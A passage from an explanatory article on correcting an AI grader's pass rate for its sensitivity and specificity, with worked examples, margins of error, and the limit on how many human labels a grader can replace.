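Suppose the grader passes 74% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. The corrected success rate is 0.34 / 0.55, or 62%. In 100 conversations, the grader passes about 59 of the 62 successes and wrongly passes 15 of the 38 failures, for a total of 74.

The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because the grader then passes successes and failures equally often and its verdicts contain no information.

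A more likely mistake is to use one pair of error rates for all models. Suppose a second tested model also succeeds in 62% of conversations, but it comes from the grader's family, and the grader catches only 40% of its failures. The grader passes 82% of its conversations. Correcting that figure with the grader's 60% specificity on the first model gives a success rate of 76%, which widens the second model's false lead from 8 points to 14. Avoiding this requires people to label conversations from each tested model, or at least from related and unrelated models separately.

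The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the grader scores 1,000 conversations and people label a random 100 of them. About 38 of the labelled conversations will be failures, so the estimate of specificity is rough. The approximate margins of error are:

| Method | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 13 |
| The 100 human labels alone | 10 |
| Grader's score, adjusted by its average difference from people | 8.5 |

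In the last method, if the grader passes 74 of the 100 labelled conversations and people pass 62, the evaluator subtracts 12 percentage points from the grader's score on all 1,000. This is simpler and more precise than the formula, which does worse than even the human labels alone because it ignores how many of the labelled conversations succeeded. The formula is more useful when a large earlier study has measured the grader's error rates on similar conversations.

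The labels are most useful if people assign them to a random sample without seeing the grader's verdict. Balog and colleagues also warn against using a language model only to fill gaps in a set of human labels, because the standard would then be different, and often more lenient, for systems with more gaps.

### How many labels a grader can save

Even a fairly good grader can replace fewer than half of the human labels. If its verdicts are free and the evaluator combines them optimally with the human labels, the share of labels still needed for the same precision is about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. For the grader in the first example, ρ² is 0.37, so 63 human labels with the grader give about the same precision as 100 without it.

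Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the grader is no more accurate than the model it is testing, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers are often in this position because their new model is better than any available grader. If they would need 1,000 human labels alone to measure its success rate precisely enough, they will still need at least 500 with the grader's help, however many conversations it scores.
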